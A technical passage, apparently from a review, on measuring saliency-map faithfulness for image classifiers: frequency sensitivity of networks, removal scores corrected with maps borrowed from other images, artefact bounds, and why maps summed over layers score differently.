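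Both groups that measured gradient spectra also changed them, which gives stronger evidence than comparing existing models. Krishnamachari and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed the gradient towards a chosen frequency band. The networks became most sensitive to noise in that band, whether it covered low or middle frequencies. A CIFAR-10 network pushed towards low frequencies also kept 78.3% accuracy on severely blurred images, compared with 18.6% for the ordinary network.

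Chan and colleagues used a similar penalty and got a milder effect. Their low-frequency CIFAR-10 network was more accurate than the ordinary one on 14 of 19 types of image damage and almost equally accurate on clean images, but slightly less accurate on contrast changes (73.5% against 75.1%). Together, the two experiments suggest that the gradient's spectrum influences which patterns do harm.

### Vision transformers and newer models

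Unlike VGG-16 and ResNet-50, a vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines them by self-attention, in which each patch receives a weighted average of information from the others. Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, showed that this averaging mostly weakens high frequencies inside the network, while convolutional layers amplify them. This resembles the difference between the three-pixel average and the neighbour-comparing filter. When they added noise from one narrow frequency band at a time, high-frequency noise hurt ResNet most and low-frequency noise hurt the vision transformer most.

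*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) provides similar evidence for perturbations designed to mislead a classifier. The original vision transformers resisted high-frequency perturbations of this kind better than convolutional networks did, and adding convolutional blocks could reduce this advantage.

Krishnamachari and colleagues, however, found that the gradient of a vision transformer has much of its power at middle and high frequencies. Both findings can be true, because Krishnamachari and colleagues measured each frequency's share of the gradient and ignored the gradient's overall size. A network can have a large share at high frequencies and still react weakly to them. Differences in training may also explain part of the discrepancy.

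Training matters at least as much as architecture in *FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studies vision transformers that learn from unlabelled images. The standard model classified 78.6% of clean images correctly in a 100-class version of ImageNet, but averaged 53% under four low-frequency kinds of damage, such as fog, and 33% under four kinds of noise. Those kinds of damage differ in strength, so the gap doesn't prove a greater sensitivity to high frequencies. In a cleaner comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained the same network for the same number of epochs with and without random noise in one square patch of each image. The noise patches raised average accuracy under the four kinds of noise from 23% to 47%, and slightly raised accuracy on clean images.

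In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) used a test from research on human vision. They showed models band-limited noise at varying contrast and asked whether a pattern was present. They counted a model as more sensitive to a frequency if it answered yes half the time at a lower contrast. For only two models, both versions of InternVL3, which answers questions about images, they then added noise of equal strength from each band to photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell most at the frequency each model detected best, which was in the middle of the range rather than at the fine end.

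Results from 2026 are just as varied:

- *The Shape of Events* (2026) added noise close to the finest frequency a pixel grid can hold to ImageNet photographs. The baseline model lost 29.6 percentage points of accuracy, while a version trained by what the paper calls event distillation lost 12.2.
- *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) removed low frequencies from images in which texture determines the class. CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions, lost a great deal of accuracy. DINOv2, which learns from images alone, gained some. Of the models in the comparison, only its larger successor DINOv3 showed no skew towards low frequencies.
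- Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, analysed misleading perturbations for convolutional ImageNet networks. Their power was low at the lowest frequencies and rose towards the high ones. (These figures also come from rings, so part of the rise is automatic.)

Shao and colleagues also warn against sorting frequencies into just two groups. They trained some networks to imitate recordings of human brain activity. The more robust networks relied less on the octave from 56 to 112 cycles per image, as one might expect, but they also relied less on the one from 7 to 14. When the researchers pushed networks towards low frequencies directly, the networks' reliance on those frequencies shifted far more than it had in the brain-guided networks, but robustness improved only modestly.

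### Classifiers that react more to smooth patterns

Adversarially trained classifiers are the clearest exception. Krishnamachari and colleagues found them most sensitive to low frequencies in every dataset and architecture they examined. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*. They removed frequencies instead of pixels from CIFAR-10 images, one at a time, and measured the fall in the class score. Removing middle or high frequencies had little or no effect on adversarially trained networks.

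A classifier doesn't need special training to behave this way. SVHN is a collection of house-number photographs whose digits are mostly broad, simple shapes. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the single-wave experiment with a norm of 4 on 1,000 images the networks had classified correctly. Their normally trained SVHN network was sensitive to low frequencies but not high ones, while their CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to both. The images in both collections are the same size, but the two networks had different designs, which may also have contributed to the difference. Krishnamachari and colleagues used ResNet-50 for both collections and again found low-frequency sensitivity for SVHN and high-frequency sensitivity for CIFAR-10, which makes the data the more likely explanation.

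Ordinary photographs can produce the same pattern as house numbers. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, found that a normally trained network for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, was much more vulnerable to low-frequency waves than to high-frequency ones. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, restricted deliberate attacks to one frequency at a time. High frequencies worked best against normally trained CIFAR-10 networks, whereas for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet the gradients pointed to low and middle frequencies. These ImageNet results concern attacks chosen to do the most damage possible, and removal masks are seldom chosen that way.

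### Accidental and worst-case patterns

*SmoothFool* (Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues, 2019) showed that smooth patterns can fool a network. The method finds the direction in which the decision changes soonest, blurs it, and moves the image along the blurred direction until the decision flips. With a blur of two pixels, it fooled VGG-16 and ResNet-101 on more than 99.9% of the ImageNet photographs they had classified correctly. The smooth perturbations were about twice as large as the smallest unrestricted ones. Dabouei and colleagues attribute the extra size to the gradient's high-frequency structure, since blurring turns the perturbation away from the steepest direction.

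Much smoother perturbations also worked, though less often. On CIFAR-10, perturbations smoothed with a blur about as wide as the image still succeeded on half the photographs. Blurring that widely amounts to adding one carefully chosen constant to each colour channel, so a perturbation designed for the network can succeed even when it is completely smooth.

Unlike a worst-case perturbation, a mask taken from an unrelated image is not fitted to the gradient. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given gradient. To first order, a random perturbation must typically be about 390 times as large as the worst one to change the score by the same amount. Worst-case results show what is possible for a given texture but give little evidence of how often it happens by accident. The experiments with random waves are better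 evidence of that.

A network can be sensitive mainly to coarse patterns and still be vulnerable to deliberate attack. Huang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network only on images without high frequencies. It was sensitive mainly to low frequencies and classified 92% of ordinary images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.05% under attack. Ignoring fine patterns had made it no safer, because an attacker could use coarser ones.

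Perturbations guided by gradient saliency maps fall between random perturbations and adversarial attacks. When pixels are ranked by signed gradient × input, blacking out the top k lowers the score more, to first order, than blacking out any other k pixels. Such a map can flip the decision early because it is fine-grained, because it follows the network's own weak points, or because it marks the evidence a person would call relevant. Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to follow individual pixels in this way. Maps borrowed from other images are not matched to the gradient of the image under test, so their remaining effect is closer to that of texture alone.

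Whether fine patterns affect a classifier more than smooth ones depends on the classifier. They did in the normally trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 that Grabska-Barwińska tested, but an adversarially trained ResNet-50 or a network trained to recognise house numbers could react the other way. Anyone who wants to correct a removal score for texture therefore has to measure the effect on the classifier under test, and measure it again if that classifier is retrained.

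## Measuring the artefact with maps borrowed from other images

Grabska-Barwińska measures the artefact with shuffled maps, which the same saliency method produced for other photographs. They share the texture of the image's own map but not its content, so their effect shows roughly how the texture alone changes the classifier's decision.

### From the decision flip to a corrected score

For an image x and a saliency method, the procedure runs as follows:

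1. Compute the saliency map s of x and rank the pixels by it, either least important first or most important first.
2. Remove pixels in that order until the classifier's top class changes. Call the altered image at this point x_s.
3. Record the removal score e(x, s) = 1 − ‖x_s‖/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel values.
4. Pick another image at random and take the map ξ that the same method gives for it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on x, with ξ in place of s, to get e(x, ξ).
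5. Repeat step 4 with several such shuffled maps and average the results.
6. Subtract to get the corrected score, δe = e(x, s) − e(x, ξ).

The subscript in e₋ and δe₋ marks least-important-first removal, and the subscript in e₊ and δe₊ marks most-important-first removal. For a good map, δe₋ should be positive and δe₊ negative. If δe is close to zero, the map did no better on its own image than maps made for other images.

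Stopping at the flip makes e depend on the runner-up class. A photograph of one dog breed can flip to a similar breed after a small disturbance, while an object with no similar class among the 1,000 takes more disturbance to flip. The subtraction removes much of this difference because the shuffled maps are tested on the same image, with the same runner-up.

A 2021 follow-up by Grabska-Barwińska, Rannen-Triki and colleagues, *Towards Better Visual Explanations for Deep Image Classifiers*, supports this. It uses five borrowed maps per image and counts the share of pixels removed instead of the share of the norm. For 5,000 photographs, the researchers ranked the pixels at random and measured how many they could remove before VGG-16's decision changed. If the decision changed early in a random order, it tended to change early in the reverse order too, with a rank correlation of 0.93. After they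 subtracted the scores of other random orders, the correlation was close to zero, so most of the variation in the raw scores had come from how easily the decision changed for each image.

### What a removal score of 0.04 means

The removal score compares norms, not squared norms, which makes it look smaller than the change to the image. Grabska-Barwińska doesn't state the infill, but the formula makes most sense if removed pixels become zero. In that case the share of the squared signal removed is

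1 − (1 − e)².

A score of 0.04 therefore means that 7.8% of the squared signal has been removed, and a score of 0.10 means 19%. On an evenly bright image, these are also the shares of pixels removed. When the most important pixels are removed first, VGG-16's decision flips at a score of about 4%, by which point nearly twice that share of the image has been removed.

The conversion is also nonlinear. Going from 0.10 to 0.20 removes another 17% of the squared signal, while going from 0.50 to 0.60 removes another 9%. Two methods with the same δe can therefore differ in how much extra image the test removes if their shuffled maps start from different levels.

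### Why random pixels are the wrong control

Suppose that a removal score is the sum of a texture effect t, which is the same for all maps from one method, and a content effect c, which depends on how well the map fits the image. Then

δe = [t + c(x, s)] − [t + c(x, ξ)] = c(x, s) − c(x, ξ),

and the texture effect drops out. If the control is a uniformly random order with its own texture effect t_r, the result contains an extra term, t − t_r. Because random removal creates so many edges, this term is positive for most maps and largest for smooth ones. It raises a smooth map's apparent quality in least-important-first removal and lowers it in most-important-first removal.

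Here is an invented example with least-important-first removal:

| | Rough map | Smooth map |
|---|---|---|
| e₋ with the image's own map | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| e₋ with shuffled maps from the same method | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| δe₋ | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| e₋ with random pixels | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Own map minus random pixels | 0.12 | 0.27 |

By e₋ alone the smooth map looks almost twice as good, and against random pixels more than twice as good. Shuffled maps show that the whole advantage comes from texture. (In squared signal, the rough map even comes out slightly ahead, with 13.8 extra percentage points against 11.4.)

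On ResNet-50, Grabska-Barwińska could remove about 10% more of the image's signal before the decision flipped when she used the best single-layer maps instead of shuffled ones. For input gradients, the gain was only about 2%. Each method's shuffled maps had the same texture as its real maps, so even if smooth patterns generally flip the decision later, that can't straightforwardly explain the difference between the methods.

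The correction also changes the results for VGG-16 when the most important pixels are removed first. Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues had to remove 12–14% of the pixels to flip the decision with gradient maps, about 10% with DeepMaps, their method of adding up maps from several layers, and about 20% when they chose pixels at random. Gradient maps needed about 10 percentage points fewer pixels than borrowed gradient maps, and DeepMaps almost 20 fewer than borrowed DeepMaps, so the borrowed maps must have flipped the decision at 22–24% and almost 30%, respectively. The advantage of DeepMaps over random pixels is therefore only about 10 points, about half its advantage over borrowed maps.

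Other papers also show the weakness of random pixels, though they don't use borrowed maps. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022), a random mask scored 0.13 on deletion, where lower is better. SmoothGrad scored 0.08 and gradient × input 0.10, but the paper's own learned masks scored 0.13 with a smoothness penalty and 0.21 without one. The paper calls the deletion score uninformative in most cases. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that existing removal tests often distinguish poorly between valid maps and randomly generated ones.

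*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses uniform random pixels as the baseline, in tests on classifiers of silicon-wafer images. For one convolutional network, DenseNet121, the heatmap did worse than the random order on deletion (0.544 against 0.508) and slightly better on insertion (0.501 against 0.494). A smooth but reasonable map could produce this pattern, and so could a map with hardly any relevant content. Comparing the heatmap with a map of matching texture would help to tell these two cases apart. The paper's result for a small vision transformer is easier to accept, because the heatmap scored 0.221 on deletion and random pixels scored 0.480.

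### Comparing methods image by image

Removal scores vary widely with the size of the region that matters. Much more background can be removed when a bird fills a tenth of the picture than when a dog fills the frame. Grabska-Barwińska therefore compares two methods image by image and applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences.

Suppose methods A and B have the following values of δe₋ on four images:

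| Image | A | B | A − B | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.31 | 0.27 | +0.04 | 4 |
| Dog | 0.12 | 0.10 | +0.02 | 2 |
| Boat | 0.22 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 1 |
| Crowd | 0.05 | 0.02 | +0.03 | 3 |

The means differ by 0.02, while method A's scores range over 0.26. That range does not affect the signed-rank test, which adds up the ranks of the positive differences and gives 9 out of a possible 10. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and a total of 9 or more would occur in 2 of the 16 possible outcomes. Four images are too few to tell whether the methods differ, but with thousands of images the test can detect very small differences.

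They can also make a very small difference look impressive. In the follow-up, Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues compared methods on 5,000 images, and many of the p-values were as low as 10⁻²⁰⁰. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM beat DeepMaps in the corrected most-important-first test with p < 0.04, but it won on only 51.1% of the images. A p-value only measures how unlikely such a result would be by chance, so a developer choosing between the two methods would learn more from the 51.1% win rate.

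### Putting a ceiling on the artefact

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, use borrowed maps to work out how much of a drop in accuracy could be an artefact. They rank the pixels of ImageNet validation photographs by importance, replace a growing share of them with pixels from a heavily blurred copy, and track ResNet-50's accuracy. F is the area between the original accuracy and the accuracy curve when they replace the most important pixels first, up to a chosen share n. U is the same area when they replace the least important pixels first.

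Each area contains a loss due to missing information, with subscript I, and a loss due to the artefact, with subscript A:

F = F_I + F_A and U = U_I + U_A.

Only F and U can be measured. To limit F_A, Brocki and Chung repeat both removals with masks from other images, marked with a superscript s. The derivation has five steps.

1. For the borrowed masks, F^s − U^s = (F_I^s − U_I^s) + (F_A^s − U_A^s).
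2. A borrowed ranking is unrelated to the image, so its top pixels should hold about as much information as its bottom ones. Then F_I^s ≈ U_I^s, and F^s − U^s ≈ F_A^s − U_A^s.
3. If the artefact depends on the pattern and not on the image underneath, F_A^s ≈ F_A and U_A^s ≈ U_A. Hence F^s − U^s ≈ F_A − U_A.
4. Rearranging gives F_A ≈ U_A + F^s − U^s.
5. Removing information can't raise accuracy on these assumptions, so U_I ≥ 0 and U_A ≤ U. Therefore F_A ≤ δ = U + F^s − U^s.

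Unlike δe, which is a corrected score, this δ is an upper bound on the artefact. Removing the least important pixels should remove little information, so the resulting loss of accuracy limits how large the artefact can be. The borrowed masks then adjust for the possibility that a map's most important pixels may form a rougher or smoother pattern than its least important ones. The part of F that comes from missing information must lie between F − δ and F.

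With a fifth of the pixels replaced, the intervals are narrow. All values are multiplied by 100.

| Ranking | F | δ | Loss from missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.8 | 0.4 | 3.4 to 3.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.5 to 4.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.8 to 6.0 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 5.7 | 0.2 | 5.5 to 5.7 |
| Random | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 to 2.1 |

Squared SmoothGrad squares the gradients before averaging them. Dividing an area by 0.2 gives the average loss of accuracy over the first fifth of the pixels. Perturbing pixels in SmoothGrad's order lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points on average, of which at most 1 was artefact. Random order lowered it by 10.5 points, of which up to 4 were artefact. The intervals for the four saliency methods do not overlap, so Brocki and Chung conclude that the artefact is too small to change the ranking. At 40% of the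 pixels, however, the intervals for SmoothGrad (16.3 to 17.3) and Squared SmoothGrad (15.8 to 16.8) overlap.

The entry for random pixels doesn't follow from the formula above. In a random ranking, most-important-first and least-important-first are both random orders, so on average U = F and F^s = U^s. The ceiling is then F, which is 2.1, so the interval runs from 0 to 2.1 and all of the damage could be artefact.

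The table lists 0.8 because Brocki and Chung calculate its errors with a variant from their appendix. The variant replaces each method's own U and U^s with those of squared SmoothGrad, which had the smallest U, and sets F^s − U^s to zero wherever it is negative. It therefore requires the stronger assumption that borrowed masks from two different methods remove equal amounts of information. The retraining results of Song and colleagues suggest that the random order removes less information than squared SmoothGrad's more clustered order. If so, F^s − U^s is too low, and so is the ceiling.

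The small errors also come from a fairly mild test, because blurred pixels fit their surroundings better than black ones and all four saliency methods in the table derive from input gradients. The table includes no coarse map like Grad-CAM's, so it doesn't show whether the artefact distorts a comparison between coarse and fine maps. In *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, Brocki and Chung (2023) later trained the classifier on perturbed images instead.

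### Objects in the middle of the picture

Both uses of borrowed maps assume that a map made for another image is unrelated to the image under test. But photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a map made for a photo of a boat often marks the area where the dog is in a photo of a dog.

Least-important-first removal with the borrowed map then leaves the dog until late, which makes e(x, ξ) too high, while most-important-first removal takes the dog out early and makes it too low. Either way, δe moves towards zero and the test underrates a good map. This probably affects broad maps more than narrow ones, since two large regions in the middle of a picture will almost always overlap.

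Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues ran into this problem with their own method. DeepMaps let them remove 60% of the pixels, least important first, before VGG-16 changed its decision. Two unrelated maps that each keep 40% of the image would share 40% of the kept area by chance, and central subjects raise that share. They also measured how consistently each test ranked the saliency methods from one image to the next. Subtracting the scores of borrowed maps made the most-important-first tests more consistent and the least-important-first tests less consistent, which they attribute partly to photographs with centred subjects. They recommend the corrected score for most-important-first removal and the uncorrected score for least-important-first removal. This avoids the overlap problem but leaves the texture effect in the least-important-first score.

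Research on human eye movements has dealt with the same difficulty. In that field, a "saliency model" predicts where people look, and people tend to look at the centre of an image. The shuffled AUC compares a model's predictions at the places where people looked in one image with its predictions at the places where they looked in other images. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) explains that a model that predicts only the centre scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The measure also penalises models that combine a centre bias with other information, even though people do have that bias.

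The equivalent penalty for classifiers is more serious. If a network always relies on the middle of the image, perhaps because the subject was centred in all its training photographs, a faithful saliency map would mark the middle every time. Borrowed maps would then do just as well as the image's own, so the map's δe would be zero. A corrected score therefore measures how specific a map is to its image, which can penalise a faithful map.

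Several groups have tried to make the borrowed maps less central or more comparable. Brocki and Chung shift each borrowed mask horizontally and vertically by a random 10 to 100 pixels. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020), a paper on eye movements, takes its comparison points from the images whose patterns differ most from the tested image's. In removal tests, that choice could overcorrect, because a map selected for marking a different place would cover the object less often than chance and make δe too large.

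The opposite approach is to choose more similar images. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tests whether a detector's highest-scoring locations fall on the marked defect in a product photograph. The test removes no pixels, but it uses a closely related control. Deng compares each detector's output with the correct defect mask and with the masks of all other images, then takes the difference between the two overlap rates.

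On one set of 33 images, a detector raised an alarm and hit the defect in 68.7% of evaluations. With masks from other images the rate was 68.0%, so almost none of the overlap was specific to the image. In a separate set of magnetic-tile photographs, the rate was 26.0% with each image's own mask and 5.8% with borrowed masks. When Deng borrowed masks only from defects of the same class, the borrowed-mask rate rose to 7.5%, and the gap shrank from 20.3 to 18.5 percentage points. Borrowing dog maps only from other dogs would probably make δe stricter in the same way. Deng points out, though, that such a comparison has little power when the images share both appearance and position.

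### Edges that follow the image

A map made for the dog photograph often changes value along the dog's outline, where the photograph does too. Removing pixels up to that outline leaves an edge where the photograph already had one. A borrowed map cuts across fur, lawn and sky, and so adds edges in new places. Its artefact is then larger than that of the image's own map, and the texture effects of the two maps don't cancel.

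As a result, the shuffled maps flip the decision too soon, which makes e(x, ξ) too low. In least-important-first removal, this makes δe₋ too large and overstates the map's quality. In most-important-first removal, it brings δe₊ closer to zero and understates the map's quality. A large δe₋ with a weak δe₊ would be a reason to suspect this cause.

Gradient maps can have the opposite problem in most-important-first removal, because they follow the network's weak points on the image being tested and maps borrowed from other images don't. Brocki and Chung assume that the artefact carries over between images, and defend this by contrasting the artefact with adversarial perturbations, which an optimiser fits to one image. The assumption is weakest for gradient maps, because they are also partly fitted to the image. The corrected score then reflects how well the map finds weak points as well as evidence.

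The infill can create a similar mismatch. Grabska-Barwińska and colleagues replaced removed pixels with the average colour of the dataset, a grey that their network receives as zero. Gradient × input gives pixels that are already this grey a score of zero and ranks them last, and replacing them changes nothing. A borrowed map isn't based on where this image is grey, so the subtraction doesn't remove gradient × input's advantage. After correction, gradient × input ranked first in one test, which removed the least important 10% of pixels and tracked the class score. The researchers advise against using that test.

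### When the two effects don't add

The subtraction cancels the effect of texture only if the effects of texture and content are additive in e. They may be additive in the class score but not in e, because e measures how far removal can go before the decision flips.

Suppose the top class leads by 1 point. Each unit of e lowers the lead by i points through lost evidence and by a points through texture, so the decision flips when (a + i)·e = 1, or e = 1/(a + i). Suppose also that two methods rank the evidence equally well and differ only in a. In least-important-first removal, both have i = 1 when each map is applied to its own image and i = 3 when the maps are shuffled.

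| | Smooth method, a = 1 | Rough method, a = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| e₋ with own map | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| e₋ with shuffled maps | 1/4 = 0.25 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| δe₋ | 0.25 | 0.025 |

For the same content, the smooth method's corrected score is ten times the rough method's. The rough pattern flips the decision so early that the order of the pixels has little effect. Removing the most important pixels first has the same bias. When i = 5 and each method uses its own map, δe₊ is −0.083 for the smooth method and −0.017 for the rough one.

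This effect could account for some of the fivefold gap between ResNet-50's best single-layer maps and its input gradients. The invented numbers can't be used to estimate how much, and the single-layer maps may well be better too. Comparing 1/e would solve the problem in this example, since 4 − 2 and 10 − 8 are both 2, but a real network's score doesn't fall in a straight line. Reporting e(x, ξ) next to δe is more practical, because readers can then see how large δe could have been for each method.

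The ceiling on F_A has a related weakness. Once perturbation guided by a good map has removed much of the evidence, the classifier is close to changing its decision, and the same texture can affect that decision more than it would under a borrowed map. F_A^s then underestimates F_A, so the ceiling is too low.

### Where zero lies

The norm in e depends on which colour counts as zero. Suppose a white dog on a black background covers 20% of the image, and the decision flips once half of the dog is gone, whatever else is missing and whatever the infill. If a perfect map is used to remove the least important pixels first, the decision flips after the entire background and half of the dog are gone, which is 90% of the pixels. With a shuffled map unrelated to the dog, pixels disappear from the dog and the background at the same rate, so the decision flips at 50%.

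Here, the perfect map's δe₋ depends on which grey level is represented by zero. If black is zero, the background contributes nothing to the norm. The perfect and shuffled orders both remove half of the squared signal and get e₋ = 0.29, so δe₋ is 0. If mid-grey is zero, black and white pixels contribute equally. The perfect map then gets e₋ = 0.68 and the shuffled map 0.29, so δe₋ is 0.39.

When black is encoded as zero, finding a dark background improves δe₋ only a little, while finding a bright one improves it more. Averaging over many photographs evens this out only if saliency methods don't differ in how they treat bright and dark areas, but gradient × input clearly differs from the others. The 2021 follow-up avoids the dependence on the norm by counting pixels.

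### Simpler controls in later work

Several papers from 2026 use controls that take less computation but match fewer properties of the map. *AnswerMap* (2026), which explains the answers of models that take images and text, deletes the region its map marks and then a random region of the same size. Any difference in effect can't be due to the size of the deleted region, but the random region's outline can still be rougher or smoother. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) accepts a method as working only if its average advantage over a trivial control, paired image by image, is clearly above zero. This statistical criterion is strict, but the control for the removal test is a random map whose texture isn't matched to that of the map being tested.

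*READ* (2026), which studies video models, adds a map that marks the centre and reports how concentrated and how connected each method's maps are. The centre map can show how much of a score comes from where subjects usually are. The connectedness figures at least let readers see when a method wins with unusually smooth maps.

A control from brain research preserves a map's texture without borrowing a map from another image. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) uses a spin test, which rotates a map of the brain's surface on a sphere. The rotation moves every feature to a new place but preserves how strongly neighbouring points resemble each other. Because a photograph has borders, a shifted saliency map would have to wrap round or lose a strip. Flipping the map left to right would keep its texture exactly, but for a centred, symmetrical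 object, the flipped map would mark almost the same pixels.

*Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) subtracts the score of the map's reversed ranking from the map's own score. This takes two runs of the removal test, whereas using five borrowed maps takes six. On a small tabular dataset with ten variables, the researchers tested all 3,628,800 possible rankings for each of five inputs. The difference in scores ordered 85% of pairs of rankings the same way as the original score, and random controls needed more than six samples to match that.

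Unlike the rows of a table, images have spatial texture. Reversing the ranking in an image keeps the same values but swaps the highest-ranked pixels with the lowest-ranked, and Grabska-Barwińska found that even shuffled maps score differently in the two orders. The same map can produce compact holes in one order and speckle in the other, so the difference between the two scores still includes a texture effect.

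## Why maps summed over layers score differently from single-layer maps

Grabska-Barwińska made a saliency map at every layer of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and added them up from the top layer down. In both networks, she could remove more of an image before the decision flipped when she used shuffled versions of these sums than when she used shuffled single-layer maps, so part of a summed map's score must come from its texture.

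### From one layer to a sum

A single-layer map starts from a layer's activities, the values h that the layer outputs. Each position (i, j) of the grid has one activity per channel φ. The map multiplies each activity by the gradient of the class score with respect to it and adds up the channels:

a_ij = Σ_φ h_ijφ · ∂f_c/∂h_ijφ.

This is gradient × input with the layer's activities in place of the pixels. To make a saliency map, Grabska-Barwińska takes the absolute value, rescales the grid to run from 0 to 1, and enlarges it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation. A summed map adds the enlarged maps from the top layer down to a chosen layer l₀. Averaging the maps ranks the pixels in the same order as summing them.

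Rescaling doesn't change the ranking within one layer, but it affects how much each layer contributes to a sum. If a map has one extreme peak, nearly all its other values are close to 0 after rescaling, so it hardly affects the ranking away from that peak. A map with evenly spread values has much more influence there.

Taking absolute values before summing matters most in ResNet-50, where large regions of the map change sign from one layer to the next and would partly cancel in a signed sum. When Grabska-Barwińska retrained the network without bias terms (the constants a layer adds to its outputs), the signs agreed much better across layers, and summing signed maps did less harm. Her best saliency maps, which don't use the signs anyway, did not improve.

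### FullGrad and its bias terms

Srinivas and Fleuret started from those bias terms. In a network of rectified linear units with biases b_n, the class score splits exactly into an input part and a bias part:

f(x) = Σ_k x_k · ∂f/∂x_k + Σ_n b_n · ∂f/∂b_n.

For f(x) = 2·max(0, 3x − 1) at x = 1, the output is 4. The gradient with respect to x is 6, so the input part is 6 × 1 = 6. The bias is −1 and its gradient is 2, so the bias part is −2. The two parts add up to 4, while gradient × input alone overstates the output by half.

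A convolutional filter uses the same bias at every position, so its bias part forms a grid, which is simply the gradient at each position times a constant. FullGrad adds up all these grids:

S(x) = ψ(∇f(x) ⊙ x) + Σ_l Σ_c ψ(b_c · ∂f/∂z_c).

Here ⊙ denotes element-by-element multiplication, z_c is the output of channel c in layer l before rectification, and ψ takes the absolute value of its input, rescales it and enlarges it. Because of ψ, the values in the finished map no longer add up to the class score.

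FullGrad applies ψ to every channel separately, so a layer with more channels gets more weight. VGG-16 has 4,224 channels in its 13 convolutional layers, and 3,072 of them (73%) belong to the six layers with 28 × 28 or 14 × 14 grids. If all layers had equal weight, those six would have 46% of the total. Grabska-Barwińska therefore argues that FullGrad over-emphasises coarse maps. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer to keep channels separate because each can then contribute independently to a location's saliency, and they found that this gave the sharpest maps.

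The map also depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after the channels are added. Suppose two channels contribute 0.6 and −0.5 at the same position. FullGrad takes absolute values first, which gives 1.1, so it keeps positions where the evidence is strong but mixed. Grabska-Barwińska's method adds first and then takes the absolute value, which gives 0.1 and discards most of that evidence.

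Srinivas and Fleuret found that the best choice of ψ, FullGrad's post-processing function, depended on the test. On handwritten digits, a version without absolute values or rescaling was better at picking the pixels that turn an 8 into a 3, but it did worse in their main tests. A good removal score for FullGrad therefore partly reflects post-processing that suits removal tests.

In VGG-16, Grabska-Barwińska found that activity maps had a higher δe₋ than bias maps in every layer, with p-values from below 10⁻⁵ in layer 3 to below 10⁻¹³⁰ in the last layer. Both kinds of map have the same grid at a given layer, so resolution can't explain the difference. She concludes that FullGrad works because it combines layers, not because it accounts for the whole class score. But her FullGrad baseline adds the bias maps per layer instead of per channel. The published version gives coarse layers more weight,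 so it is probably smoother than her baseline and might have a higher e₋.

### From 49 values to 50,176 pixels

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues point out in *CAMERAS* that 99.9% of the values in an enlarged map from ResNet-50's 7 × 7 layer come from interpolation. The values change linearly between the centres of neighbouring cells, so even a change from 0 to 1 is spread over 32 pixels. In a map enlarged from a 56 × 56 layer, the same change is spread over four pixels.

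The grid limits how fine the removed pattern can be. The table gives each grid's highest frequency and its total border when removed and intact cells alternate in a chessboard pattern.

| Grid | Pixels per cell | Highest frequency, cycles per image | Longest border, in pixel-edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 32 × 32 | 3.5 | 2,688 |
| 14 × 14 | 16 × 16 | 7 | 5,824 |
| 28 × 28 | 8 × 8 | 14 | 12,096 |
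| 56 × 56 | 4 × 4 | 28 | 24,640 |
| 112 × 112 | 2 × 2 | 56 | 49,728 |
| 224 × 224 | 1 × 1 | 112 | 99,904 |

The frequencies are for the map before thresholding. A fine grid allows speckle but doesn't guarantee it, since a map at any resolution can be smooth if neighbouring cells have similar values.

The enlargement method can affect even the corrected score. When Grabska-Barwińska replaced bilinear enlargement with what she calls linear resizing, the δe₋ of the VGG-16 maps fell by about half, and every hidden layer dropped below the plain gradient. She didn't change the network or the values in the grids. Since the shuffled maps went through the same resizing, subtracting their scores evidently doesn't remove every effect of texture.

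### Why adding layers smooths a map

Consider a row of eight pixels and two layers, one coarse and one fine.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse layer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fine layer | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

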